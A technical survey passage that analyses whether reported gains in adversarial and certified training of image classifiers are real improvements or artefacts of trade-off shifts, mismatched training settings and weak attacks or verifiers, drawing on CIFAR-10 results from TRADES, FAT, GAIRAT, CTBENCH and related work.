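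For example, suppose the baseline has 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and the new model has 82% and 54%. With a larger training radius, the baseline method reaches 52% robust accuracy at 82% clean accuracy. A better attack lowers the new model's robust accuracy by 1.5 points and leaves the baseline's unchanged. Of the four-point gain, two points are a trade-off shift, 1.5 are mismeasurement, and only half a point is an outward move.

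Finding $R_B(c_N)$ requires training the baseline at other settings of its trade-off parameter, with the same network, data, schedule and test. A full sweep isn't necessary, because any baseline model with at least the new model's clean accuracy puts a lower limit on $R_B(c_N)$, and therefore an upper limit on the outward move. Checking for mismeasurement requires running stronger attacks, and attacks of different kinds, on both models. These attacks can't show exactly how much the original test overestimated a model's robust accuracy, but the overestimate is at least the share of test examples on which they succeed and the original test failed.

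### PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART

In the comparison by Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10 without extra data, PGD adversarial training has 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy, TRADES has 82.74% and 51.91%, and MART has 80.51% and 51.93%. Switching from PGD training to TRADES lowers clean accuracy by 2.11 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.11. In TRADES's own beta sweep, raising beta from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.10 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.97. Changing the method had almost the same effect as raising beta, which suggests a move along the trade-off curve.

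The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The sweep used ResNet-18 and PGD-20, while Gowal and colleagues used a wider network and much stronger attacks. Their clean accuracy for PGD training also varied by 1.20 points between runs, so the true cost could easily be one point or three. Pang and colleagues also trained both methods with matching settings, and the exchange rate differs a lot from one comparison to the next:

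| Change | Clean (points) | Robust (points) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 3 to 5 within TRADES, ResNet-18 | −2.10 | +0.97 | 0.46 |
| PGD training to TRADES, WRN-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | −2.11 | +1.11 | 0.53 |
| The same with extra images (Gowal and colleagues) | −2.57 | +1.04 | 0.40 |
| PGD training to TRADES, ResNet-18 (Pang and colleagues) | −2.29 | +0.45 | 0.20 |
| PGD training to TRADES, WRN-34-10 (Pang and colleagues) | −2.03 | +1.64 | 0.81 |

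The rates range from 0.20 to 0.81, so the closeness of 0.46 and 0.53 is partly luck. Even a perfect match couldn't show whether the reported gain is a move along the curve, because two curves can have the same slope while one lies above the other.

The curve of PGD adversarial training is better evidence, and Gowal and colleagues measured a small part of it by enlarging the training radius. At 9.6/255, PGD training came within 0.10 points of TRADES's robust accuracy and had 0.86 points more clean accuracy. A larger radius could therefore account for at least 1.01 points of the 1.11-point gain in robust accuracy, without any change of method. An outward move of the curve could account for at most 0.10 points, which is less than the 0.23 points by which robust accuracy varies between runs.

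Gowal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that TRADES is the better method. They were responding to Rice and others, who had reported that PGD training matched the newer methods when stopped before it overfitted. When Gowal and colleagues used early stopping for every method, TRADES still had the higher robust accuracy, both with and without extra images. PGD training kept more clean accuracy, however, and they followed up with the experiment on the training radius and found that PGD training could "close the gap to TRADES".

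Some of their other results do favour TRADES. A version of TRADES that uses cross-entropy in its training attack, as PGD training does, reached 83.01% clean and 52.76% robust accuracy. That is 0.95 points more robust accuracy and 0.59 points less clean accuracy than the PGD-trained model at 9.6/255. With the extra images, the robust accuracy of PGD training had nearly levelled off at 58.77% as the radius grew, while TRADES reached 59.45% at the standard radius. Up to 0.68 points of TRADES's 1.04-point gain there could therefore come from a better curve. TRADES may well have a slightly better curve at the robust end, but the two rows that papers usually compare are poor evidence for it.

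The case for MART is weaker. The PGD-trained model at 9.6/255 has only 0.12 points less robust accuracy than MART and 3.09 points more clean accuracy, and the version of TRADES that uses cross-entropy in its attack dominates MART.

### The same set-up for both methods

A baseline curve is useful only if the rest of the training recipe matches. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, shows how much can go wrong. Pang and colleagues went through the code or papers of 21 adversarial training methods and found three different values in use. They then trained PGD adversarial training and TRADES on WRN-34-10 at several values. Pairing their results in every way gives these differences between TRADES and PGD training, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

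| Weight decay, PGD training | Weight decay, TRADES | Clean difference | Robust difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0002 | −1.64 | +2.22 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0005 | −2.10 | +5.11 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0002 | −1.57 | −1.25 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | −2.03 | +1.64 |

TRADES has robust accuracy five points higher than PGD training in one pairing, but lower clean and robust accuracy in another, though neither loss function has changed. Such mismatches in weight decay are realistic. The original TRADES code used 0.0002, as Mądry and colleagues had, while Rice and others used 0.0005 for the strong PGD-trained baseline that made TRADES look unnecessary.

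Increasing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised PGD training's robust accuracy by 3.47 points and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.07 points. Weight decay therefore isn't a trade-off parameter here. The change moved the model outward from the trade-off curve, and by more than most new losses do. If a paper uses the better value only for its own method, the gain will appear to come from the new loss.

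### Friendly adversarial training

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) weakens the attack used in training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued that PGD often pushes a picture far across the decision boundary, among pictures of another class. The network then has to give different labels to inputs that it can hardly tell apart, which lowers its clean accuracy. FAT therefore lets PGD take only $\tau$ more steps once the network misclassifies the perturbed picture, where $\tau$ is usually between 0 and 3. If $\tau$ equals the full number of steps, FAT is the same as PGD adversarial training.

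They claimed that a network can be robust without any loss of clean accuracy. On WRN-32-10, FAT had 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% robust accuracy under PGD-20, against 87.30% and 45.80% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, their robust accuracies were nearly equal, at 46.82% and 46.80%. By these figures, FAT gained two points of clean accuracy without losing robust accuracy, which would be an outward move.

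There were already reasons for caution. Zhang, Xu and colleagues copied the baseline's figures from an earlier paper and used only gradient-based attacks. They also found that as $\tau$ grows, clean accuracy falls steadily while robust accuracy rises and then levels off, and they wrote that $\tau$ "helps manage this trade-off". The original TRADES model had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20. When they combined FAT with TRADES at beta 6, one model had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy (86.60% and 55.98%), and another, trained at twice the radius, had lower clean accuracy but higher robust accuracy (84.39% and 57.12%). By 2025, Wang, Mo and colleagues were listing FAT, along with the half-half loss and TRADES at beta 1, as a method that aims at better clean accuracy.

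Pang and colleagues tested the early stop on its own, with AutoAttack. They let $\tau$ rise by one at two points during training, for example after 40 and 70 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). On ResNet-18, that schedule moved clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.52%, accuracy under PGD-10 from 53.58% to 52.65%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 46.6%. The changes for all their schedules, in points, were:

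| Network | Epochs at which $\tau$ rises | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 70 | +4.00 | −0.93 | −1.91 |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 100 | +4.04 | −0.36 | −2.47 |
| ResNet-18 | 60 and 100 | +3.15 | −0.68 | −2.55 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 70 | +2.22 | −0.54 | −2.00 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 100 | +2.18 | −1.11 | −2.75 |
| WRN-34-10 | 60 and 100 | +2.74 | −0.19 | −2.38 |

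Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack fell by about two points or more in every case, and PGD-10 failed to detect at least half of that loss. The seemingly free gain was therefore partly a move along the trade-off curve and partly a measurement error.

A shift along the curve can still be worthwhile. With the 40-and-70 schedule on ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell by 0.48 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. Lowering beta from 4 to 1 in the TRADES sweep covers nearly the same range of clean accuracy on the same kind of network, but robust accuracy (under PGD-20) fell by 1.4 points per point gained. The loss was also 1.4 points when switching from PGD training to the half-half loss, in the ResNet-18 results of Wang, Mo and colleagues. Stopping the attack early seems to sacrifice less robust accuracy per point gained than these two changes, so FAT may have a better curve than its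 rivals on small networks.

On the wider networks the advantage disappears. The early stop lost between 0.87 and 1.26 points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy gained, while the half-half loss lost 0.67. But all these rates come from different papers with different recipes, so they can't replace a direct test. That would require running PGD adversarial training at radii below 8/255 in the set-up of Pang and colleagues until clean accuracy reached 86.5%, and then running AutoAttack at 8/255.

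### Undeclared trade-off settings

Papers present beta, the training radius and $\tau$ as ways to balance the two accuracies, but other settings can change the balance without being described that way. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that the settings that matter most for robustness also tend to control how much clean accuracy a model loses. It proposes an automatic search over these settings for the most robust model that keeps the loss of clean accuracy within a fixed limit. A baseline tuned this way would be much harder to beat than one using the usual defaults.

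One such setting is the mode of batch normalisation. Batch-normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network by their mean and variance. In train mode they compute these from the current batch of pictures, and in eval mode they use running averages stored from earlier batches. An attack during training can run in either mode. The TRADES code uses eval mode, while Mądry and colleagues and Rice and others used train mode. Pang and colleagues tried both for PGD adversarial training on six networks. Switching from train to eval mode changed the accuracies by these amounts, in points:

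| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.96 | +0.24 |
| SENet-18 | +1.91 | +0.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | +0.95 | −0.34 |
| GoogLeNet | +1.29 | +0.10 |
| DPN26 | +0.89 | −0.20 |
| WRN-34-10 | +1.31 | −0.26 |

Clean accuracy rose on every network. Robust accuracy rose on three and fell on three, always by so little that noise could explain much of the change. When Pang and colleagues trained TRADES five times on WRN-34-10, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points at one radius and 0.24 at a nearly identical one. So in these comparisons, eval mode at worst gave up a little robust accuracy for higher clean accuracy. But when combined with a smoother activation function and slightly softened training labels, it lowered both accuracies on WRN-34-10, by 0.08 and 0.80 points.

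With eval mode, PGD adversarial training on WRN-34-10 reaches 87.38% clean accuracy and 51.93% under AutoAttack. FAT's most robust early-stopping schedule on that network gave 88.29% and 50.19%. Compared with this stronger baseline, FAT gains 0.91 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.74 points of robust accuracy, or 1.9 points lost per point gained. On ResNet-18, the change of baseline raises that rate from 0.48 to 0.71, which is still a reasonable trade. FAT might also gain from eval mode, so the comparison would be fairer if both methods used it.

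The loss that the training attack maximizes has a larger effect. PGD adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues replaced it in the attack with the divergence that TRADES uses and left the rest of the method unchanged. Clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21%, and robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.53%. The 3.4-point change in clean accuracy is larger than the difference between PGD training and TRADES, but most tables don't mention this setting. The change probably occurs because the new attack is designed to change the prediction in any way rather than to produce a wrong label, so it is less harmful on average.

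The opposite swap in TRADES, from divergence to cross-entropy, raised clean accuracy by 0.27 points and robust accuracy by 0.85 when training used only CIFAR-10. With extra images, it raised clean accuracy by 0.76 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.47. The same change can therefore look like it moves the curve outward on one dataset and like a move along the curve on a larger one.

### Gains that a stronger attack removes

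A model's gradients can keep PGD from finding perturbations that would fool it. This is called gradient masking, and it raises measured robust accuracy without making the model robust. Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking. In their most extreme case, a very large network trained with MART and extra images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Their best TRADES model, a network of the same size with several other improvements, had 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack. A reader who saw only the PGD-20 figure for the MART model would have thought it was the best by far.

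Masking can also make a move along the curve look like an outward shift of the curve. Gowal and colleagues tested a variant of PGD adversarial training whose attack increases the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. Against 40 steps of PGD on the same margin loss, the variant beat standard PGD training on both clean accuracy (85.12% to 84.85%) and robust accuracy (54.72% to 53.87%). Under the full suite of attacks, its robust accuracy was only 48.79%, two points below the standard version's 50.80%.

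The distortion is smaller but still matters for the larger-radius version of ReBAT in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. Its best checkpoint beat standard ReBAT by 1.02 points of robust accuracy under PGD-20, but by only 0.19 points under AutoAttack.

**TRADES.** Even a trusted method can produce masked models, and it can do so at random. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained TRADES twice on CIFAR-100 at beta 3, with nothing different except the random seed:

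| Run | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable model beats the regular one on both clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy, but under AutoAttack it has about half the regular model's robust accuracy. Researchers who train several copies and keep the one with the best PGD accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, exposes the problem. PGD uses far more information about the model, so it should reduce accuracy more than Square Attack does, but on the unstable model it reduces accuracy much less.

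Li and colleagues then counted how many of ten runs were unstable at each of several settings, all with a learning rate of 0.1. They called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack.

| Beta | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PGD can overestimate robust accuracy at low beta, the end of the curve with high clean accuracy, and not at the other end. The curve then looks flatter than it is, and gains in clean accuracy seem to reduce robust accuracy less than they do. The TRADES sweep on ResNet-18 also used a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and a PGD test. It was on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues found instability less likely, but it may still underestimate how much robust accuracy is lost for each point of clean accuracy gained.

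Li and colleagues trace the problem to the robustness term in TRADES, which ignores the label. The network can learn to defeat this particular attack by making its loss surface jagged around each picture. In some epochs, training accuracy on perturbed pictures even rose above accuracy on clean ones, which makes no sense for a working attack. To detect the problem during training, they used a measure called the first-order stationary condition. For a picture $x$ and the perturbed picture $x^k$ that the attack has reached after $k$ steps,

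$$\text{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla_x \ell(x^k) \big\rangle$$

This estimates how much further the attack's loss $\ell$ could rise if its slope stayed constant from $x^k$ onwards. A value near zero means that the attack has converged, and a high value means that it has not. Li and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the training images when the value exceeds a threshold. Some runs recovered on their own, with a slight drop in clean training accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, includes this work and still lists gradient masking as an unsolved problem in evaluation.

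*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which gives some training pictures more weight than others. It counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify each picture. Pictures that need few steps are close to the decision boundary, and they get a larger weight in the loss after the first 30 epochs. The paper reported that GAIRAT had lower error on attacked test pictures than ordinary adversarial training.

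Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and made one change to PGD, multiplying the network's output scores by 10 before computing the loss. The scaling can't change any prediction, since the highest score stays the highest, but it does change the gradients that PGD follows.

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-20, scaled scores (%) | Lowest of four attacks (%) |
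|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 86.62 | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 |
| FAT | 88.18 | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 |
| GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 43.89 | 43.27 |

The last column also covers a longer PGD attack with five random starts, with and without scaling. GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead to more than two points behind. It also has the lowest clean accuracy, so both other methods dominate it. Scaling weakened the attack against PGD training and FAT, so the scaled attack isn't stronger against every model. Because the strongest attack differs between models, a fair comparison uses the lowest result for each.

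Running PGD for longer wouldn't have exposed the problem, since Hitaj and colleagues report that even 200 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Recent papers still use step counts as a check. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, for example, argues that its defence doesn't rely on gradient masking because its lead is steady across attack strengths and Square Attack does less damage than gradient-based attacks. The comparison with Square Attack would have caught the unstable TRADES model. A defence that fails such checks is suspect, but GAIRAT shows that passing one of them is only weak evidence of robustness.

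Other methods that reweight training images have the same weakness. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that GAIRAT had low accuracy under AutoAttack and proposed a replacement, MAIL. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) then found that both GAIRAT and MAIL beat plain adversarial training under PGD but did much worse than it under AutoAttack.

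Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation that also covers MART. They measured the gap between a network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other. After plain adversarial training, the gaps fall into two groups, small ones for hard pictures and large ones for easy pictures. After training with MART, GAIRAT or MAIL, the gaps form a single group close to zero. These methods put more weight on hard pictures, which didn't widen their gaps, and less on easy pictures, which let those gaps shrink. An attack then needs to change the scores only slightly to flip a prediction, even if PGD fails to find such a change.

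**Dummy classes.** AutoAttack exposes all of these cases, but a defence can also get past AutoAttack. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) presents a defence meant to relax the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, it adds a "dummy" partner for each of the ten real classes, so the network has twenty outputs. Training steers a clean cat image to "cat" and an attacked one to "dummy cat", and "dummy cat" counts as "cat" in the final prediction.

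Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why this defeats AutoAttack. AutoAttack tries to push the score for "cat" below some other score, and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat". The attack ends there, and the final prediction is still right. To fool the network, an attack must get a score from a different class above both of them:

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

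Here $K$ is the number of real classes, $z_y$ is the score for the correct class and $z_{y+K}$ is the score for its dummy. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores together, with more weight on whichever is harder to lower. A leading defence of this type had 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 29.52% under the new attack, well below the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD adversarial training. The defence had appeared to avoid the trade-off because AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by 29 points. DBAT, the method with separate output classes for clean and adversarial images, also doubles the output layer. It should be tested in the same way before its unusually high clean accuracy for its robustness is taken as evidence of a better trade-off curve.

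## The same problem in certified training

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that an attack happens to find, which may not be the worst ones. Certified training computes a number that the worst-case loss provably can't exceed, and adjusts the network's weights to lower that number. For any picture, the three losses are in a fixed order:

$$L_{\text{PGD}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}$$

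Certified training aims to produce a network whose robustness a verifier can prove. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training at a radius of 2/255. It had 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds for each. Certified training of the same architecture gave up to 64.41% certified accuracy, with 78.82% clean accuracy. The loss in clean accuracy is much larger at 8/255, where the best certified model has 54.28%, compared with 78.71% for PGD adversarial training.

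### Interval bound propagation

The usual way to compute the upper bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. IBP replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains all the values the number could take. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that fits on two lines:

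$$
\begin{aligned}
h &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \\
y &= 2 - h
\end{aligned}
$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each be anything from −1 to 1, their sum is between −2 and 2, so $h$ is between 0 and 2, and so is $y$. This proves, with only a few additions, that $y$ is never negative for any of these inputs.

The interval for $y$ is exact in this case, but IBP intervals are usually too wide. Suppose a network computes $s = x_1 + x_2$ and $d = x_1 - x_2$ and then adds them. The result is $2x_1$, which is between −2 and 2. IBP uses only the separate intervals for $s$ and $d$, which are both −2 to 2, so it gives −4 to 4. But $s$ and $d$ can't both be 2, because $s$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and $d$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$. In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer.

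For a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, an interval with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ becomes

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

At the last layer, IBP training takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and computes the cross-entropy $L_{\text{bound}}$ from those scores. If the correct class still has the highest score, the picture is certified.

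*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that the crude bound from interval propagation can work because the network adapts to it during training, until the intervals are fairly tight. Computing the bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. But weights that keep the intervals narrow also restrict what the network can learn, which lowers clean accuracy.

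Their loss already had a trade-off parameter, $\kappa$:

$$\kappa\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{bound}}$$

They started training at $\kappa = 1$, which is ordinary training, and lowered $\kappa$ to ½. A 2021 recipe by Shi and others removed the clean term, which fixes $\kappa$ at 0. Later papers mostly compared their methods with this version, so the standard IBP baseline was a single point at one end of the trade-off curve.

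### SABR and MTL-IBP

SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), applies IBP to a smaller box. For each picture, it runs PGD to find an adversarial example, places a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around it, and moves the box where needed to keep it within the allowed perturbations. It then computes the IBP loss for that box. With $\lambda = 1$, the box covers every allowed perturbation and SABR equals IBP. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a single adversarial example and SABR becomes PGD adversarial training.

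MTL-IBP keeps the full box and mixes two losses. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define it as

$$(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{bound}}$$

De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if one parameter, $\alpha$, moves it continuously from the PGD adversarial training loss ($\alpha = 0$) to the IBP loss ($\alpha = 1$). They argue that this property matters more than the particular formula.

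Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound any more, except at the IBP end. The guarantee comes from running the verifier on the finished network. De Palma and colleagues point out that the best $\alpha$ therefore depends on the verifier. Mao and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 models with IBP as the verifier and with MN-BaB, a much slower program that splits a difficult case into easier ones. The radius is 2/255, and the last column gives accuracy under attack.

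| Training | Clean (%) | Certified by IBP (%) | Certified by MN-BaB (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The two verifiers rank the three models in opposite orders. A weak verifier's error, like a weak attack's, is much larger for some models than for others. With MN-BaB and a strong attack, the uncertainty is small. The true robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP model is between 64.41% and 67.69%.

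### What CTBENCH optimises

Papers on certified training had often copied the results of earlier methods from the original publications, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to compare the methods fairly. They put six certified training methods into one code base, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, tuned each method's settings, and used the same seven-layer network and verifier for all of them. Besides IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, the benchmark includes CROWN-IBP, which tightens the IBP bound at the last layer; TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest; and STAPS, which combines TAPS with SABR's smaller box.

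This removes many of the mismatches that make published gains hard to interpret, but choosing the best setting in the search still requires a criterion. Mao and colleagues say they aim to maximise certified accuracy and regard improvements in clean accuracy as "a bonus".

Their own trade-off curves show what this criterion selects. They varied $\lambda$ for SABR and STAPS and $\alpha$ for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Moving away from the IBP end weakens the regularisation that keeps intervals narrow. As it weakened, clean and certified accuracy both rose at first, then certified accuracy fell steeply while clean accuracy kept rising. Müller and colleagues had found the same pattern for SABR with MN-BaB as the verifier, but with IBP as the verifier, certified accuracy fell quickly as the box shrank.

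The heavily regularised models are therefore dominated, like the TRADES models with the highest betas in the ResNet-10 sweep. The useful part of the curve starts at the peak of certified accuracy, which is the point selected by tuning for certified accuracy alone. If the peak is smooth, the curve is nearly flat around it, so slightly weaker regularisation would raise clean accuracy while barely lowering certified accuracy.

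### Radius 8/255: a gain in the other column

At a radius of 8/255, CTBENCH seems to show that MTL-IBP is hardly better than plain IBP. These are the CIFAR-10 figures from the original publications and after Mao and colleagues retuned both methods:

| Method | Published: clean (%) | Published: certified (%) | CTBENCH: clean (%) | CTBENCH: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.94 | 34.97 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
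| MTL-IBP | 53.35 | 35.44 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| Lead of MTL-IBP | 4.41 | 0.47 | 5.77 | 0.13 |

Retuning reduced MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy from 0.47 to 0.13 points. The standard deviation over three training runs was 0.28 points for IBP and 0.18 for MTL-IBP, so the remaining lead is within the noise. Mao and colleagues' conclusion that the claimed advantage of recent methods over IBP drops significantly at large radii is correct for certified accuracy.

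However, the lead in clean accuracy grew from 4.41 to 5.77 points. Averaged over three runs, the lead is 4.98 points, about ten times the larger of the two standard deviations. Five of the six methods in the benchmark are within 0.30 points of each other in certified accuracy, but their clean accuracy ranges from 48.51% to 54.28%, and the MTL-IBP model dominates the IBP model. Someone who sorted the benchmark by certified accuracy might miss this improvement and conclude that there had been none since IBP.

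### Radius 2/255: a benchmark's own gains

Mao and colleagues report that nearly all methods do better in CTBENCH than in the original papers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, most of these improvements came with lower clean accuracy:

| Method | Published: clean / certified (%) | CTBENCH: clean / certified (%) | Clean change | Certified change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | +0.65 | +3.14 |
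| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | −3.92 | +3.14 |
| TAPS | 75.09 / 61.56 | 74.44 / 61.27 | −0.65 | −0.29 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | −1.38 | +0.77 |
| STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 77.05 / 64.21 | −2.71 | +1.23 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | −1.29 | +1.17 |

Only IBP improved on both measures. CROWN-IBP, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP gained certified accuracy but lost clean accuracy, so part of the benchmark's improvement may come from trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

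The selected settings are consistent with that. For SABR and STAPS, the search selected a training radius of 3/255, the largest available, for a test radius of 2/255. Training with a radius larger than the test radius usually favours robustness over clean accuracy. For SABR, the search also gave clean images 30% of the loss weight, which favours clean accuracy. The choice of verifier probably does not explain the gains of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, because MN-BaB and OVAL, the two verifiers that earlier papers relied on for their strongest results, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 test images.

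The table exaggerates both changes for CROWN-IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the published model had a different architecture and a longer training schedule. When they trained CROWN-IBP on the standard network with earlier settings, clean accuracy was 67.26%, about the same as in CTBENCH. Most of the 3.92-point drop could therefore come from the change of network. The published certified accuracy also appears to come from a verifier that needs less compute. The CTBENCH model has a certified accuracy of 54.86% when verified with CROWN-IBP bounds instead of MN-BaB, so the verifier could account for up to 2.25 of the 3.14 points gained.

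Mao and colleagues' table may slightly understate the gains, because they used one fixed random seed for every method, while the published figures are the best of three runs. To tell a shift along the trade-off curve from an outward move of the curve, they would need the curves of the original recipes, for example the certified accuracy that SABR's original recipe reaches at 77.86% clean accuracy.

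### ACERT and the untuned baseline

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) had already compared trade-off curves in *Adaptive Certified Training*. Their method, ACERT, gives each training picture its own radius, the largest at which IBP can currently certify it, up to a fixed maximum. This makes training less demanding on pictures that the network can't yet certify at the full radius. The motivation resembles that of friendly adversarial training.

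They measured robustness by the average certified radius, as a percentage of the maximum, and used IBP as the verifier for every model. They also kept $\kappa$, the weight on clean loss, and varied it for both ACERT and plain IBP. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum radius of 8.8/255, the results include these models:

| Method | $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Average certified radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
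| IBP | 0 | 48.94 | 41.23 |
| IBP | 0.8 | 62.84 | 40.70 |
| SABR | 0 | 52.38 | 42.45 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21 | 41.80 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63 | 41.20 |

Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.8 gave plain IBP 13.90 more points of clean accuracy and reduced the average certified radius by only 0.53 points. SABR dominates IBP at $\kappa = 0$, but neither dominates at $\kappa = 0.8$, where IBP has 10.46 points more clean accuracy than SABR and a radius 1.75 points smaller. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, tuned IBP has 30.67% clean accuracy and a radius of 19.90%, against 28.85% and 19.99% for SABR. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that IBP performs similarly to SABR once its $\kappa$ is tuned and both methods are evaluated with the same verifier.

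That conclusion somewhat favors IBP, because the comparison used a tuned $\kappa$ for IBP but only a single published SABR model for each dataset. The IBP verifier can also badly underestimate the robustness of SABR models, as the CTBENCH results at 2/255 show. The comparison is good evidence that earlier papers had used a weak baseline, but it doesn't establish that SABR's curve is no better than IBP's.

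The comparison between ACERT and IBP is fairer, because Nurlanov and colleagues traced both curves by varying $\kappa$. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT has an average certified radius of 18%, twice the 9% of IBP. At about 62% clean accuracy, the gap narrows to 41.80% against 40.70%, even though the IBP model has slightly higher clean accuracy. ACERT is ahead at both levels, but its certified radius is double that of IBP only where clean accuracy is high. Each ACERT training step also takes about 3.3 times as long, so a comparison at equal computing time might favour it less.

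### Retuning for both accuracies

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos repeated the comparison with a different criterion. For each of four methods, they searched over all the main settings together, including $\kappa$, $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and the training radius, and kept the models on that method's Pareto frontier. Each search took 300 training runs per dataset and radius. The table compares one of the resulting CIFAR-10 models for each method with the CTBENCH model:

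| Radius | Method | CTBENCH: clean / certified (%) | Kaulen and colleagues: clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
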